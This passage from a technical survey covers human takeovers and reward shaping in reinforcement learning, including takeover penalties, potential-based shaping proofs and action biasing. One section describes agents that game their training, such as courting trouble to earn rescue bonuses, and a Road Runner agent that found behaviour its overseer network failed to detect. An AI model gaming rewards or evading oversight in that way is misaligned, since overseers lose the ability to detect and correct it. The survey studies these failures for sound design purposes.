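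These comparisons cannot isolate the penalty's effect, because the other two methods also penalize takeovers. Wu and colleagues did train versions of PHIL with parts removed, and they conclude that the penalty, the cloning loss and the replay rule all help, with the replay rule crucial to final performance. However, they report these results only as learning curves and do not quantify the penalty's contribution.

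In another test, Wu and colleagues replaced a third of the demonstrations with random actions. PHIL drove about as far as before. The rival with cloning drove 2.1 per cent less far on average, and the one without cloning drove 3.6 per cent farther. Worse guidance seems unlikely to help, so differences of this size may be mostly noise. The random actions also left the timing of the takeovers unchanged, so the test does not cover an operator who steps in at the wrong moment.

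### A small penalty spread over several steps

Iavorskaia and colleagues penalize the agent's last few steps before a takeover. In the earlier example, with λ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the penalties of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 add up to 1.75 per takeover.

The earliest step has the smallest penalty, but its value falls the most because an action's value includes the rewards that follow it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the earliest action loses 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.51, the middle one loses 1.4 and the last one loses 1. If only the last step were penalized, the losses would be 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Spreading the penalty therefore lowers the values of the early steps further. It also reduces their rewards directly, before the critic has learned to propagate the penalty back from the takeover. This requires some extra bookkeeping, because the program cannot finalize a step's reward until it is clear whether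 a takeover follows within the next few steps.

In this example, an agent that needs ten takeovers in one episode would lose 17.5, more than the reward of 10 that Iavorskaia and colleagues give for success. They therefore penalize only the first few takeovers in each episode. As a side effect, once the agent reaches that limit, further takeovers in the episode add no penalty.

Their experiments set λ to 0.05 and ρ to 0.6, with a window of three steps and a cap of two takeovers. The total penalty for one takeover is 0.098, and the maximum per episode is 0.196, about 2 per cent of the reward for success. In PHIL, a single takeover cancels the reward for success.

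The method, Res-HIL, starts from a policy trained to imitate 20 demonstrations. This base policy stays fixed while a second network learns corrections to add to its actions. When the operator takes over, the difference between the operator's action and the base policy's becomes the target for the correction. The table shows final success rates (%) on a real robot arm over 50 starting positions and three training runs. HIL-SERL is a 2025 system from Jianlan Luo's group that learns the whole task with an operator's help and has no takeover penalty.

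| Task | Base policy | HIL-SERL | Res-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg in hole, easy | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| Peg in hole, hard | 28 | 94 | 96 |
| Fitting a vent lid | 44 | 84 | 100 |
| Cable, two cameras | 46 | 0 | 88 |
| Cable, three cameras | 70 | 0 | 100 |

Res-HIL's large lead on the cable tasks could come from its base policy, since HIL-SERL has to learn the complete routine from scratch. The ablation is better evidence about the penalty. On the easy peg task, the full method reached 100 per cent in 8 minutes. Without the penalty it reached 92 per cent, had not converged after 30 minutes, and needed the operator's help throughout. Without the cloning loss it reached only 20 per cent. So a small penalty made training considerably faster, but copying the operator mattered more. This is good evidence for one easy task, though HIL-SERL also reached 100 per cent on it with no penalty, so the task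 can be learned without one.

### Operators step in at inconsistent moments

A takeover penalty assumes that the penalised steps caused the trouble. *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently operators time their takeovers. Two operators each watched 100 videos of robot failures five times and marked when they would have stepped in. For both, more than half of the marks differed by over 10 frames, a third of a second. For the second operator, 13 per cent differed by more than 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds. Res-HIL's window of three steps covers 0.43 seconds at its control rate, so it can accommodate the smaller discrepancies but not the larger ones.

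Operators may be reacting to a lack of progress rather than to a single bad action. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised simulated robots through 24 training runs, and a well-trained critic scored every step. The agent's actions just before takeovers were hardly worse than its actions at other times. The main difference was that the robot had stopped making progress over the stretch before a takeover. A penalty on the last action would therefore often fall on an ordinary one.

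This also matters for simulated operators, which usually step in when an action falls too far below a reference. Teegavarapu and colleagues built one that steps in when progress stalls. Six learning methods ranked in the same order with it as with eight real people, and the usual kind of simulated operator matched the human ranking less closely. The sample is small, but the result should worry a designer who tests a penalty only on simulated takeovers.

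Badly timed takeovers can hurt training. Luo and colleagues trained agents with a reward of −1 for the last action before a takeover and 0 for everything else. In a task where a robot hand rotates a pen, agents scored 78 on average when a simulated operator chose when to step in by judging their actions against a reference, and 35 when it stepped in at random. Simple imitation scored 54. Random takeovers did less harm in a task with a one-legged hopping robot, where the score fell from 109 to 91.

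Moving the penalty later can help when the problem is in the first moments of the takeover. *ROVE* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, places the penalty after the operator has had time to adapt to being in control. It reports that the robot wiped a whiteboard successfully 65 per cent of the time with this placement, and 50 per cent when the penalty came at the start of the takeover. The early penalty caused the training method to treat the operator's fumbling as part of the recovery. Placing the penalty slightly late is safer because it loses only a few useful steps.

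Zhang and colleagues instead accept the inconsistent timing and change the critic. Their agent earns 10 for success and loses 1 on the step just before a takeover. The same action can lead to quite different returns if an operator steps in only some of the time. Their critic predicts the spread of these returns, whereas an ordinary critic averages them. The agent then chooses, from several actions, the one whose bad outcomes are least bad. It reached 94 per cent success when pushing boxes into place, and they report a 44 per cent lead over RLIF. On two real robots, it passed 90 per cent within an hour.

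It is less certain that the gain comes from coping with operators' inconsistency. Removing the cautious choice of actions cut success by 13.4 per cent, while removing an adjustment that helps the critic learn from the large success reward cut it by 30.7 per cent. The experiments did not vary how inconsistent the operators were. In the simulated tasks, people decided only when to step in, and expert programs supplied the corrective actions.

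### Learning from takeovers without a penalty

If the moment of takeover doesn't reliably show which action was at fault, a designer can drop the penalty and still have the agent learn from what the operator does. HIL-SERL puts the operator's steps in the replay buffer and trains on the task reward. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) also keeps takeovers out of the reward, which is 10 for success and −0.05 for every other step. It uses the operator's actions as a constraint on learning, so the agent can follow the good ones but depart from them where its critic has found something better. *ReF-HIL* (2026) uses takeovers to correct the critic's estimates. Sirius, an earlier imitation method, leaves out the steps just before each takeover when it trains the robot to copy past behaviour.

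Other researchers try to improve the timing of takeovers by automating the decision. *UniIntervene* (2026) trains a model to estimate the robot's progress on its task and uses the estimate to decide when to step in. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), lets the supervising program keep learning alongside the robot, with a person ready to take over if safety requires it.

Teegavarapu and colleagues go further and pay the agent a bonus for the operator's steps. A simple bonus would have an obvious flaw. Suppose the operator drives for ten steps and each earns 0.5. The state just before the takeover now looks up to 5 points better than it is, and the agent learns to get into trouble so that somebody will rescue it. Q-OIL prevents this with two critics:

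$$Q_{\text{task}} \leftarrow R + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a') \qquad\qquad Q_{\text{bonus}} \leftarrow R + b + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

The agent chooses its actions using the second critic, but both critics use the first to estimate future reward. The bonus therefore raises the value of an operator's step by b without raising the value of the steps leading up to it. With this separation, success stayed stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, whereas with a single critic it fell as the bonus grew.

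Four people then trained simulated robots on two tasks with six methods. Q-OIL did best, and RLIF, which penalises takeovers, failed to learn in the time available. HIL-SERL also failed, so the penalty cannot fully explain RLIF's result. A cleaner comparison, on two tasks with a two-armed robot, tested Q-OIL against the same method with the bonus set to zero. With the bonus, the robot packed a bottle into a bag in 50 per cent of attempts, compared with 0 per cent without it, and poured coffee beans in 70 per cent, compared with 30 per cent. The coffee figures come from only ten attempts each.

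No study described here compares a well-chosen penalty with a well-chosen bonus for the same operators. A penalty relies on the operator's timing and a bonus relies on the operator's actions, so until such a study exists, the choice depends on which of these the designer trusts more. Operators' actions are often poor too. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' study, operators' corrections were worse than their ordinary demonstrations, which is one reason to keep the bonus small.

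### Avoiding correction is not the same as behaving well

A takeover penalty has another problem, even if the operator is perfectly consistent. It rewards the agent for not being corrected, which the agent can achieve by doing whatever the operator is used to.

Suppose the delivery robot's operator takes over once, after the first move onto the new route, and then lets the robot carry on. A penalty of p on that move lowers the route's return during training from 8.10 to 8.10 − p, so any penalty above 1.62 gives the familiar route the higher return. A penalty as large as the reward for success, like PHIL's, would be far more than enough, while one on Res-HIL's scale would not change which route has the higher return. In the example, however, the operator turns the robot back, so it never completes the new route under supervision and never learns that the reward there is 10, however small the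 penalty is.

Luo and colleagues' agents are the extreme case, because they have no task reward to pull them towards anything better than acceptable behaviour. Luo and colleagues reply with a bound on how much the agent can lose:

$$V^{*}-V^{\text{agent}} \;\le\; \min\big\{V^{*}-V^{\text{ref}},\; V^{*}-V^{\text{op}}\big\} + \frac{\delta\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

V* is the best possible return, V^op is the return from the operator's own driving, and V^ref is the return from the standard by which the operator judges. The operator tolerates actions up to δ worse than that standard. The agent's actions differ from the operator's, or from the standard's, at a rate of at most ε. With δ = 0.1, ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 2, on a scale where the best conceivable return is 100. The agent's return should then be no more than 2 points below the higher of V^op and V^ref.

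This guarantee is useful when the operator is a good judge. An operator who can recognise excellent driving but cannot produce it can still train an excellent driver. In the hopping task, agents scored 108 with corrections from an expert that scored about 15. On a real robot arm, a policy learned from an operator's takeovers alone and, after 20 minutes, fitted a peg into a tight hole every time. The guarantee is weak when the operator's standard is low, as it is for the delivery robot. It also assumes that the operator would never interrupt someone driving exactly as the operator does, which is doubtful because the operators in Zhang and colleagues' videos were inconsistent. The same inconsistency weakens Wu and colleagues' proof that their penalty leaves the best policy unchanged.

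An agent can also find behaviour that the overseer should block but fails to detect. In Road Runner, dying at the right moment lets the player repeat the easy first level and earn more points. Saunders and colleagues' overseer network blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen, where the network did not detect the danger. Deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Correcting mistakes in the network's training labels took 20 minutes and cut the death rate by a factor of 20. However, the agent had in effect been searching at random for behaviour the overseer would miss, and a penalty on detected mistakes does not discourage that search.

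The simplest protection is to keep the task reward and make the penalty small relative to it, as Iavorskaia and colleagues do. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) keeps the two completely separate. A model predicts when the operator would step in, and the prediction influences which action the agent chooses without entering the reward or the critic.

Takeovers can become rarer because the agent has improved, because it sticks to whatever the operator finds familiar, or because the operator is tired. Designers should therefore measure success by the task return in runs without an operator, and leave the penalty out of the score. Where the operator has to stay for safety, Zhang and colleagues count every run with a takeover as a failure. This keeps the operator's skill out of the agent's score, but it also lowers the score for unnecessary takeovers.

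## Checking whether the added reward changes the best policy

An added reward that seems helpful can make the wrong behaviour the best policy. In the standard example, from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) tried to train an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it was rewarded on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and not penalised on the other half.

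Toryn Klassen's 2016 lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* illustrate the problem with a bicycle in a row of four positions. Each move along the row has a reward of −1, the move from the last position to the goal has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 to the reward for every move along the row towards the goal, so these moves now have a reward of 2, while moves back still have a reward of −1. Going forward and back again gives a net reward of 1, so the bicycle can collect more than any finite reward at the goal by repeating this forever.

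The designer can fix this by also subtracting 3 for every move back. The total reward for a round trip is then −2, as it was before the designer added anything, and the bicycle still gets the extra reward for moving toward the goal.

### Rewards that cancel out

Ng and colleagues generalised this fix in 1999. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent for the change in potential at each move:

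$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the bicycle example, the potentials along the row are 0, 3, 6 and 9. Ng and colleagues proved that with a shaping term of this form, a policy is best for R + F if and only if it is best for R. This property is called policy invariance.

The proof consists of adding up the shaping rewards over a run that visits states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T:

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big)+\dots = \gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

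Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. In a run that continues forever, the term with γ^T shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, which leaves only −Φ(s₀). The agent's policy does not affect where a run starts, so the shaping term changes the return of every policy by the same amount and cannot change their order.

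The same argument works from any later state, which gives

$$Q_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

for every policy. All the actions in a state lose the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Near-best policies are safe too. If a policy falls 1 point short of the best return with the shaping term, it falls 1 point short without it.

Individual shaping rewards can still be large and positive, and an agent can collect some of them while going round a loop. But negative shaping rewards elsewhere in the loop cancel them out, so the agent cannot raise its total return by looping.

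The theorem leaves the choice of potentials open. According to Klassen's slides, the ideal potential would be the best achievable return from each state, because the shaped values would then all be zero and the agent would have little left to learn. Nobody knows those returns in advance, but a rough estimate may be enough. In one of Ng and colleagues' test problems, an agent crosses a grid on which a move goes in the intended direction at least 80 per cent of the time. They estimated the number of moves remaining from each position as its distance from the goal divided by 0.8. A person who can judge roughly how much of a task remains could supply a potential in the same way.

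### The delivery robot with a bonus and with potentials

An agreement bonus of b per move adds 2.71b to the delivery robot's return on the familiar route, which makes that route the best policy when b is above about 0.60.

Now suppose the designer turns the operator's preference into potentials instead. The depot has a potential of 0, the two intermediate points on the familiar route have 4 and 6, and the end of the run has 0. Every point on the new route has 0. The three moves on the familiar route then earn shaping rewards of

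$$0.9\times4-0=3.6,\qquad 0.9\times6-4=1.4,\qquad 0.9\times0-6=-6$$

After discounting, these add up to 3.6 + 1.26 − 4.86 = 0, so the penalty at delivery cancels the bonuses the robot received earlier.

| Added reward | Familiar route | New route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.48 | 8.10 |
| Bonus of 0.5 per agreed move | 7.84 | 8.10 |
| Bonus of 0.6 per agreed move | 8.11 | 8.10 |
| Bonus of 1 per agreed move | 9.19 | 8.10 |
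| Potentials of 0, 4, 6 and 0 | 6.48 | 8.10 |

A designer who prefers a plain bonus can still limit the loss in task return. Let b be the size of the bonus and N the largest discounted number of bonuses the agent could collect in a run. Adding the bonus doesn't lower the return of the best policy for the task, and it raises any other policy's return by at most bN, so the best policy for the shaped reward gives up at most bN in task return. In the example, N is 2.71, so a bonus of 0.6 can reduce task return by at most 1.63, and the actual reduction is 1.62. In a task that never ends, N is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 with a discount factor of 0.99, so even a bonus of 0.1 could reduce task return by as much as 10. This limit applies only to the best policy for the shaped reward, and an agent that has not finished learning can do worse.

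### How runs end

The potential of the final state can still cause a problem after the cancellation. In a run that stops after T steps, γ^TΦ(s_T) does not shrink to zero, and the agent can influence it by choosing where and when to stop. Bahrpeyma credits Marek Grześ with showing in 2017 that a badly chosen final potential changes the solution the agent learns. The usual fix is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero, as in the robot example.

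Suppose the familiar route ended at the customer's front door and the new one at the back door, and the designer gave the front door a potential of 8 because the operator wants the robot to go there. The familiar route would gain 0.729 × 8 = 5.83, far more than the 1.62 it needs to overtake the new one. This mistake is easy to make because a high potential seems natural for a goal. It is even easier to make when a neural network learns the potentials, since nothing forces the network to output zero at the end of a run, so the designer has to set that value in the program.

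### Potentials are a head start

In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved that potential-based shaping can be replaced by different starting values when an agent learns from a table of action values. One agent receives the shaping rewards. Another receives none, but starts with Φ(s) added to every action value in state s. If they otherwise start from the same table and have the same experiences, every update changes their tables by the same amount.

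The robot's first move on the familiar route shows why. If the shaped agent's estimates start at zero, the move yields 3.6 more than it estimated, all from the shaping reward. The other agent receives no reward, but it reaches a point that already has a value of 4 in its table, and 0.9 × 4 is also 3.6. The two agents also behave identically as long as their choices depend only on the differences between action values. This is true of the usual rules, such as taking the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one.

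When values are stored in a table, the designer can set the starting values and leave the reward alone. The equivalence also explains why potentials that leave the best policy unchanged can still fail to help the agent learn. Wiewiora notes that when an agent has to find a goal, starting values that are too low can make the search time grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Starting values that are too high avoid this when actions have predictable results. The robot's potentials draw it to the familiar route first. Taking the new route is still the best policy, but the robot discovers this only if it explores enough to complete the new route.

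### What "only potentials are safe" means

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which people often overstate. If a designer knows nothing about where actions lead or what the task reward is, only a potential-based shaping term is guaranteed to preserve the best policies. Bahrpeyma stresses that this does not make every other term harmful in every task.

The bonus of 0.5, for example, is not potential-based but still leaves the new route ahead. If the new route's delivery reward were 9 instead of 10, its return would be 7.29, and the same bonus would put the familiar route ahead at 7.84. The designer therefore has to know something about the rewards to use the bonus safely.

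The original converse assumed that any state might follow any other, according to the course notes *Reward Shaping*. In practice, a designer usually knows that many moves are impossible, such as the robot jumping from the depot to the customer. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) proved in *Calculus on MDPs* that potentials remain the only universally safe form even when the designer can rule out such moves. Their proof requires that whenever two different states could come next, it must be possible that the agent can choose between them. Without some such condition, the converse would fail, because a bonus for something the agent cannot influence does not change which policy is best.

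### Testing the proof for PHIL's takeover penalty

Wu and colleagues use the theorem to argue that PHIL's takeover penalty leaves the best policy unchanged. They assume that the operator always takes over when the next state would be unacceptable. Then they define a potential:

$$\Phi(s)=\begin{cases} r_{\text{pen}}/\gamma & \text{if } s \text{ is unacceptable}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

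Here the penalty r_pen is −10 and the discount factor is 0.95, so an unacceptable state has a potential of −10.53. Moving from an acceptable state to an unacceptable one gives a shaping reward of 0.95 × (−10.53) = −10, and moving between two acceptable states gives 0. Both values match the penalty applied for those moves, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the penalty is potential-based.

They have left out the move that leaves the unacceptable state, which earns a shaping reward of 0 − (−10.53) = +10.53. If the car gets out one step after the penalty, discounting reduces this reward to 0.95 × 10.53 = 10, which cancels the penalty. A longer recovery gives the same result, because each move between two unacceptable states earns 0.53, and these rewards exactly offset the extra discounting. If the run ends in the unacceptable state, the agent receives the +10.53 at that point because of the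 terminal-state condition.

PHIL never refunds its penalty, so the penalty is not potential-based and the theorem does not cover it. Adding the refund would make the theorem apply, but it would also cancel the penalty over a whole run. For the delivery robot, a penalty of 10 after the first move onto the new route would be followed one move later by a refund of 11.11, bringing the route's return back to 8.10. That would protect the best policy, but the robot would have no lasting reason to avoid takeovers.

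The timing causes another problem. The operator is already driving on the step that PHIL penalises, so the operator's steering determines the next state. If the operator avoids the danger, the car never enters the unacceptable state that the proof depends on.

Wu and colleagues' proof requires the operator to judge every state the same way each time. They concede that this is hard to maintain, because an operator's physical and mental condition varies, different operators disagree, and people cannot accurately identify the states of a system whose states are images. These reservations are sensible, but the proof would fail even with a perfectly consistent operator, because the refund would still be missing.

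A takeover penalty only subtracts reward. If the operator never interrupts a policy that is best for the task, that policy keeps its full return while the returns of the others stay the same or fall, so it remains the best even if the penalty is not based on a potential. This condition may often nearly hold in PHIL's driving tasks, where a crash is penalised as much as a takeover. It fails for the delivery robot, whose operator interrupts the better route. The designer should therefore check whether the operator would ever interrupt excellent behaviour, and could do so by having the operator watch the best available policies, including one that drives in an unfamiliar style.

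### Advice about actions

People often want to recommend an action, and a potential that depends only on the state cannot express this directly. In 2003, Eric Wiewiora, Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan extended potentials to pairs of states and actions:

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$$

The shaping rewards still cancel, but what remains now depends on the action:

$$Q_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s,a)$$

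The agent must therefore add Φ(s, a) back before it compares actions. Otherwise, good advice can lead it to choose a worse action. Suppose an adviser correctly recommends the new route and gives the first move onto it a potential of 3, with 0 for the familiar route. The shaped value of the new route is 8.10 − 3 = 5.10, while that of the familiar route is still 6.48, so an agent that acts on the shaped values takes the familiar route. Once it adds the potentials back, it compares 8.10 with 6.48 and takes the new route. Early in learning, when its estimates are close to zero, the added potentials steer it towards the recommended action.

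Someone still has to come up with the potentials. Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to remove this burden in 2015. In their method, which they called dynamic potential-based advice, a person can supply any reward at all as advice, such as 1 for every move right or down. The program learns a matching potential while the agent trains:

$$\Phi(s,a) \leftarrow \Phi(s,a) + \beta\,\big[-R^{\text{advice}}(s,a) + \gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)\big]$$

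This is the same kind of rule that the agent uses to learn action values, with β as the learning rate and a minus sign on the advice. Once the potentials settle, the bracket averages zero, so the shaping reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals, on average, the advice the person wanted to give. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the method was also policy-invariant if all the potentials started at zero, because the agent would then have nothing to add back.

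Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the error in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020). The amount to add back is the current potential, Φ_t(s, a), because the shaping rewards an agent collects from time t onwards sum to −Φ_t(s, a). The starting potential is the right correction only for the first action of training. Another way to see the problem is that, once the potentials have settled, the agent is in effect training on the task reward plus an arbitrary reward, as in the case of the circling bicycle.

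The original experiments had not revealed this because they used only good advice. Behboudian and colleagues repeated them, on a 20-by-20 grid and on the task of balancing a pole on a cart, and the method sped up learning. Then they tried bad advice on a two-by-two grid, where reaching the goal earned 1 and so did every move away from it. With their discount factor of 0.3, an agent next to the goal earns 1 by finishing, but 1 + 0.3² + 0.3⁴ + … ≈ 1.10 by repeatedly stepping away and back. Over 50 runs, agents using the original method failed to converge to the best policy, and more exploration did not help.

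Agents that added back the current potential found the best policy even with bad advice, but good advice made them learn more slowly than agents with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues attribute this slowdown to the changing potential. Positive advice pushes the potentials further below zero as training proceeds. The agent's estimates reflect the earlier, less negative potentials, while the correction uses the latest ones, so it subtracts too much from the recommended actions and makes them look worse than they are.

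So the faster version of the method can change the best policy, while the version that preserves it is slow. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2012 that potentials can change during training without changing the best policy, if the added reward for each move uses the old state's potential when the agent leaves it and the new state's potential when the agent arrives. Behboudian and colleagues instead leave the reward unchanged and use the advice only when the agent chooses an action.

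### Repaying a bonus later

A designer can also start with an ordinary bonus and deduct the same amount from the agent's later rewards. Much of this work concerns bonuses for exploring unfamiliar states, but the same approach applies to a bonus for agreeing with a person. Bahrpeyma reviews three methods by Forbes and colleagues.

In the first, published in 2024, the agent receives its bonus at every step and loses the whole discounted total on the last step, so nobody has to design a potential. With a bonus of 0.6 per agreed move, the delivery robot collects a discounted total of 1.63 on the familiar route. Discounting multiplies the last step's reward by 0.81, so the amount subtracted there has to be 1.63/0.81 = 2.01. The three shaping rewards become 0.6, 0.6 and −1.41, and the route's return stays at 6.48.

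The guarantee applies to tasks whose runs end after a set number of steps, and the bonus at each step must not depend on what the agent does later. An agreement bonus can meet the second condition, but Res-HIL's penalty does not, because the program lowers the reward for a step when a takeover follows it.

The second method, also from 2024, allows repayment in instalments:

$$F'_t = F_t - \sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^{\,i-t}F_i\,m_{t,i}$$

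The number m_{t,i} is the share of the bonus from step i that is subtracted from the agent's reward at step t. The factor γ^{i−t} increases the subtracted amount to offset the discounting of later rewards. The shares for each bonus must add up to 1 by the end of the run, and none can be subtracted before the agent receives the bonus. Within these limits, the designer can spread the subtractions over the steps in any way.

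Taking the bonus back later leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can remove the bonus's benefit. Bahrpeyma reports that in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that requires a lot of exploration, corrections of this kind did no better than exploring without shaping. The third method, from 2025, kept the benefit. It estimates the task return and the bonus return separately and, rather than taking back the full bonus, adjusts it only when it would make a worse action look as good as a better one. The method also works when runs never end or when the total bonus depends on the agent's actions.

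The drawback of this freedom is that the guarantee now depends on the learning algorithm settling on stable policies, and the correction depends on the agent's own estimates of task return. A delivery robot that has never completed the new route may estimate that route's value at zero, and the correction would then favor the familiar route. A potential avoids this problem because the cancellation does not depend on the agent's estimates.

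Lidayan and colleagues (2025) let the potential depend on everything the agent has experienced so far. Suppose an agent has to learn many related tasks, and the designer cares about how well it learns as well as its final performance. They proved that a shaping term preserves the best way of learning in this setting if and only if it is a difference of potentials over the agent's history. For ordinary training on one task, their result is weaker. If the potential can only rise during training and has an upper limit, it must eventually almost stop rising, after which it cannot give any policy much of an advantage. For any shortfall the designer is willing to accept, there is a point in training after which the agent's task return stays within it. The theorem does not specify how soon that point arrives.

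### A claim of invariance for language models

Some recent papers cite the theorem for terms that do not meet its conditions. In July 2026, Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presented MeRLa, a method for training language models. The task reward here is the score that a reward model gives to a complete response. MeRLa adds 0.3 times a second score, which comes from a small neural network that has learned from pairs of preferred and rejected responses on 64 kinds of task. Chu argues that the second score cannot change the best policy because training pushes it towards a sum of potential differences, one for each token (a word or part of a word):

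$$\Phi(x,y)=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\big[\gamma\,\varphi(x,y_{\le t})-\varphi(x,y_{<t})\big]$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and y_{≤t} is its first t tokens. With γ = 1, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving φ(x, y) − φ(x, ∅), the potential of the complete response minus that of an empty one. The potential of the empty response is the same for every policy, but the total still depends on the policy because the policy chooses the complete response. The proof sketch is correct that the total depends only on the first and last states, but it then treats the total as independent of the policy, which is the terminal-state error from the two-doors example.

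The error removes the guarantee completely. Any score for complete responses can be written in the form Chu requires by setting the potential of every unfinished response to zero and that of each complete response to its score divided by γ, so the requirement doesn't exclude any such score. Suppose the reward model gives one response 1.0 and another 0.9, and the second network gives them 0 and 0.5. With a weight of 0.3 on the second network's scores, the totals are 1.0 and 1.05, so the second response is now the best.

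Chu acknowledges that the guarantee is exact only when the "conservation loss", which measures distance from the potential-based form, is zero. Chu reports a final loss of 0.0034, but even a loss of zero would not help, for the reason just given. If Chu set the terminal potentials to zero and discounted the sum properly, the shaping term would be the same for every response to a given prompt. The main experiments use a training algorithm that compares responses to the same prompt with each other, so the term would then have no effect.

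MeRLa does appear to have an effect. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, from 84.3 to 90.8 per cent, and accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 44.5 to 53.4 per cent. These gains probably arise because the second network acts as an additional reward model and improves the objective by changing it. This may well be worthwhile, but a designer who adopts MeRLa should test the second score for errors and exploitable flaws, as with any other learned reward. Chu also claims that invariance guarantees the shaping term cannot reduce performance. Even a valid proof of invariance would not establish this, because Behboudian and colleagues' corrected method preserved the best policy but slowed the agent down.

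## Guiding the agent's choices without changing its reward

A designer can leave the reward unchanged and use human input only to influence which action the agent picks. The agent then keeps learning from the task reward, with no shaping term that could change the best policy. Najar and Chetouani distinguish guidance, which concerns an action the agent is about to take, from feedback on an action it has already taken. A feedback model can turn ratings of past actions into guidance by predicting how a person would rate an action before the agent takes it.

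Suppose the delivery robot has learned that the familiar route is worth 6.48 and the new one 8.10, and the feedback model predicts a rating of 1 for the familiar route and 0 for the new one. If the robot adds twice the predicted rating when it chooses, it compares 8.48 with 8.10 and takes the familiar route. Its estimates of the task return stay at 6.48 and 8.10, so once the weight on the rating drops below 1.62, it switches to the new route without having to relearn them.

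### Eight ways to combine ratings with a task reward

In their 2010 experiments, Knox and Stone took feedback models that people had already trained with TAMER and tested eight ways of using them to help an agent learn from a task reward. The table compares the total reward each technique earned over a run with that of an agent that had no human help. Ĥ is the rating predicted by the feedback model.

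| Technique | How it uses Ĥ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Adds Ĥ to the task reward, with a falling weight | Better |
| Extra input | Gives Ĥ to the agent as one more feature of the state and action | Worse |
| Starting values | Trains the agent's initial action values to match Ĥ | Small, inconsistent gain |
| Q augmentation | Adds Ĥ to the action values in both choices and updates, with a constant weight | Better |
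| Extra action | Adds "do what TAMER would do" to the list of actions | Depended heavily on the trainer |
| Action biasing | Adds Ĥ to the action values in choices only, with a falling weight | Best |
| Control sharing | Lets TAMER choose the action, with a falling probability | Second best |
| Potential | Rewards moves to states where the highest predicted rating is higher | Little effect |

Three of the techniques have a falling weight, w. Reward shaping trains the agent on the sum R + wĤ, as before. The other two leave the reward unchanged:

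$$\text{Action biasing:}\quad a = \arg\max_a\big[\,Q(s,a) + w\,\hat H(s,a)\,\big]$$

$$\text{Control sharing:}\quad P\big(a = \arg\max_a \hat H(s,a)\big) = \min(w, 1)$$

In all three, w falls by 2 per cent after every episode. In control sharing, w starts at 1, so TAMER chooses every action in the first episode and fewer as training goes on. The agent chooses the rest as it normally would.

The task was Mountain Car, where the agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until the car reaches the top of the hill. The agents learned by SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that updates its estimates using the action the agent takes next instead of the best one. Knox and Stone used models from two of their nineteen earlier trainers, one typical and one the best of the group, and ran each technique at least 30 times for 500 episodes. Only action biasing and control sharing earned more reward over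 the whole run than an agent that just followed the best trainer's model. Most of the successful combinations also performed better at the end than SARSA alone did after 1,000 episodes.

Knox and Stone noticed that the techniques that altered the agent's value model at the start did badly, possibly because the researchers had tuned the learning settings for the unaltered model. Techniques that influenced the agent gently and faded out smoothly did well. The weak effect of the potential suggested to them that ratings contain information about which action is better in a state, but little about which states are better. They add that the trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which cannot use information about states.

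Guidance also changed which starting values worked best. Plain SARSA did better when its estimates started at zero, but nearly all the guided agents did better when theirs started at about −120. No run of Mountain Car can earn more than zero, so estimates that start at zero can only fall. A guided agent mostly tries the actions its trainer likes, so those estimates fall first and the disliked actions begin to look better. Low starting values reverse the effect, because a good action's estimate rises when the agent tries it. Designers who add guidance to a working agent should therefore retune its starting values.

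### What happened after the trainer left

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car* (Knox, Setapen and Stone, 2011) compared reward shaping with action biasing, using live trainers for both. Across 120 sessions, two of the researchers trained the agents for ten episodes at a time, beginning at the start of learning or after 20 or 60 episodes. The weight on human feedback was high where the trainer had recently given feedback and declined after the training stopped.

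Reward shaping and action biasing both helped at first. But within 50 episodes of the trainer leaving, the performance of the agents with shaped rewards collapsed, and it took about 100 episodes to recover. Over 500 episodes, the average reward per episode was between −131 and −162 for reward shaping and between −98 and −104 for action biasing, depending on when training started and how good the feedback model was.

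Knox and colleagues explain the collapse by splitting what the agent learns into two sums, leaving out the weight:

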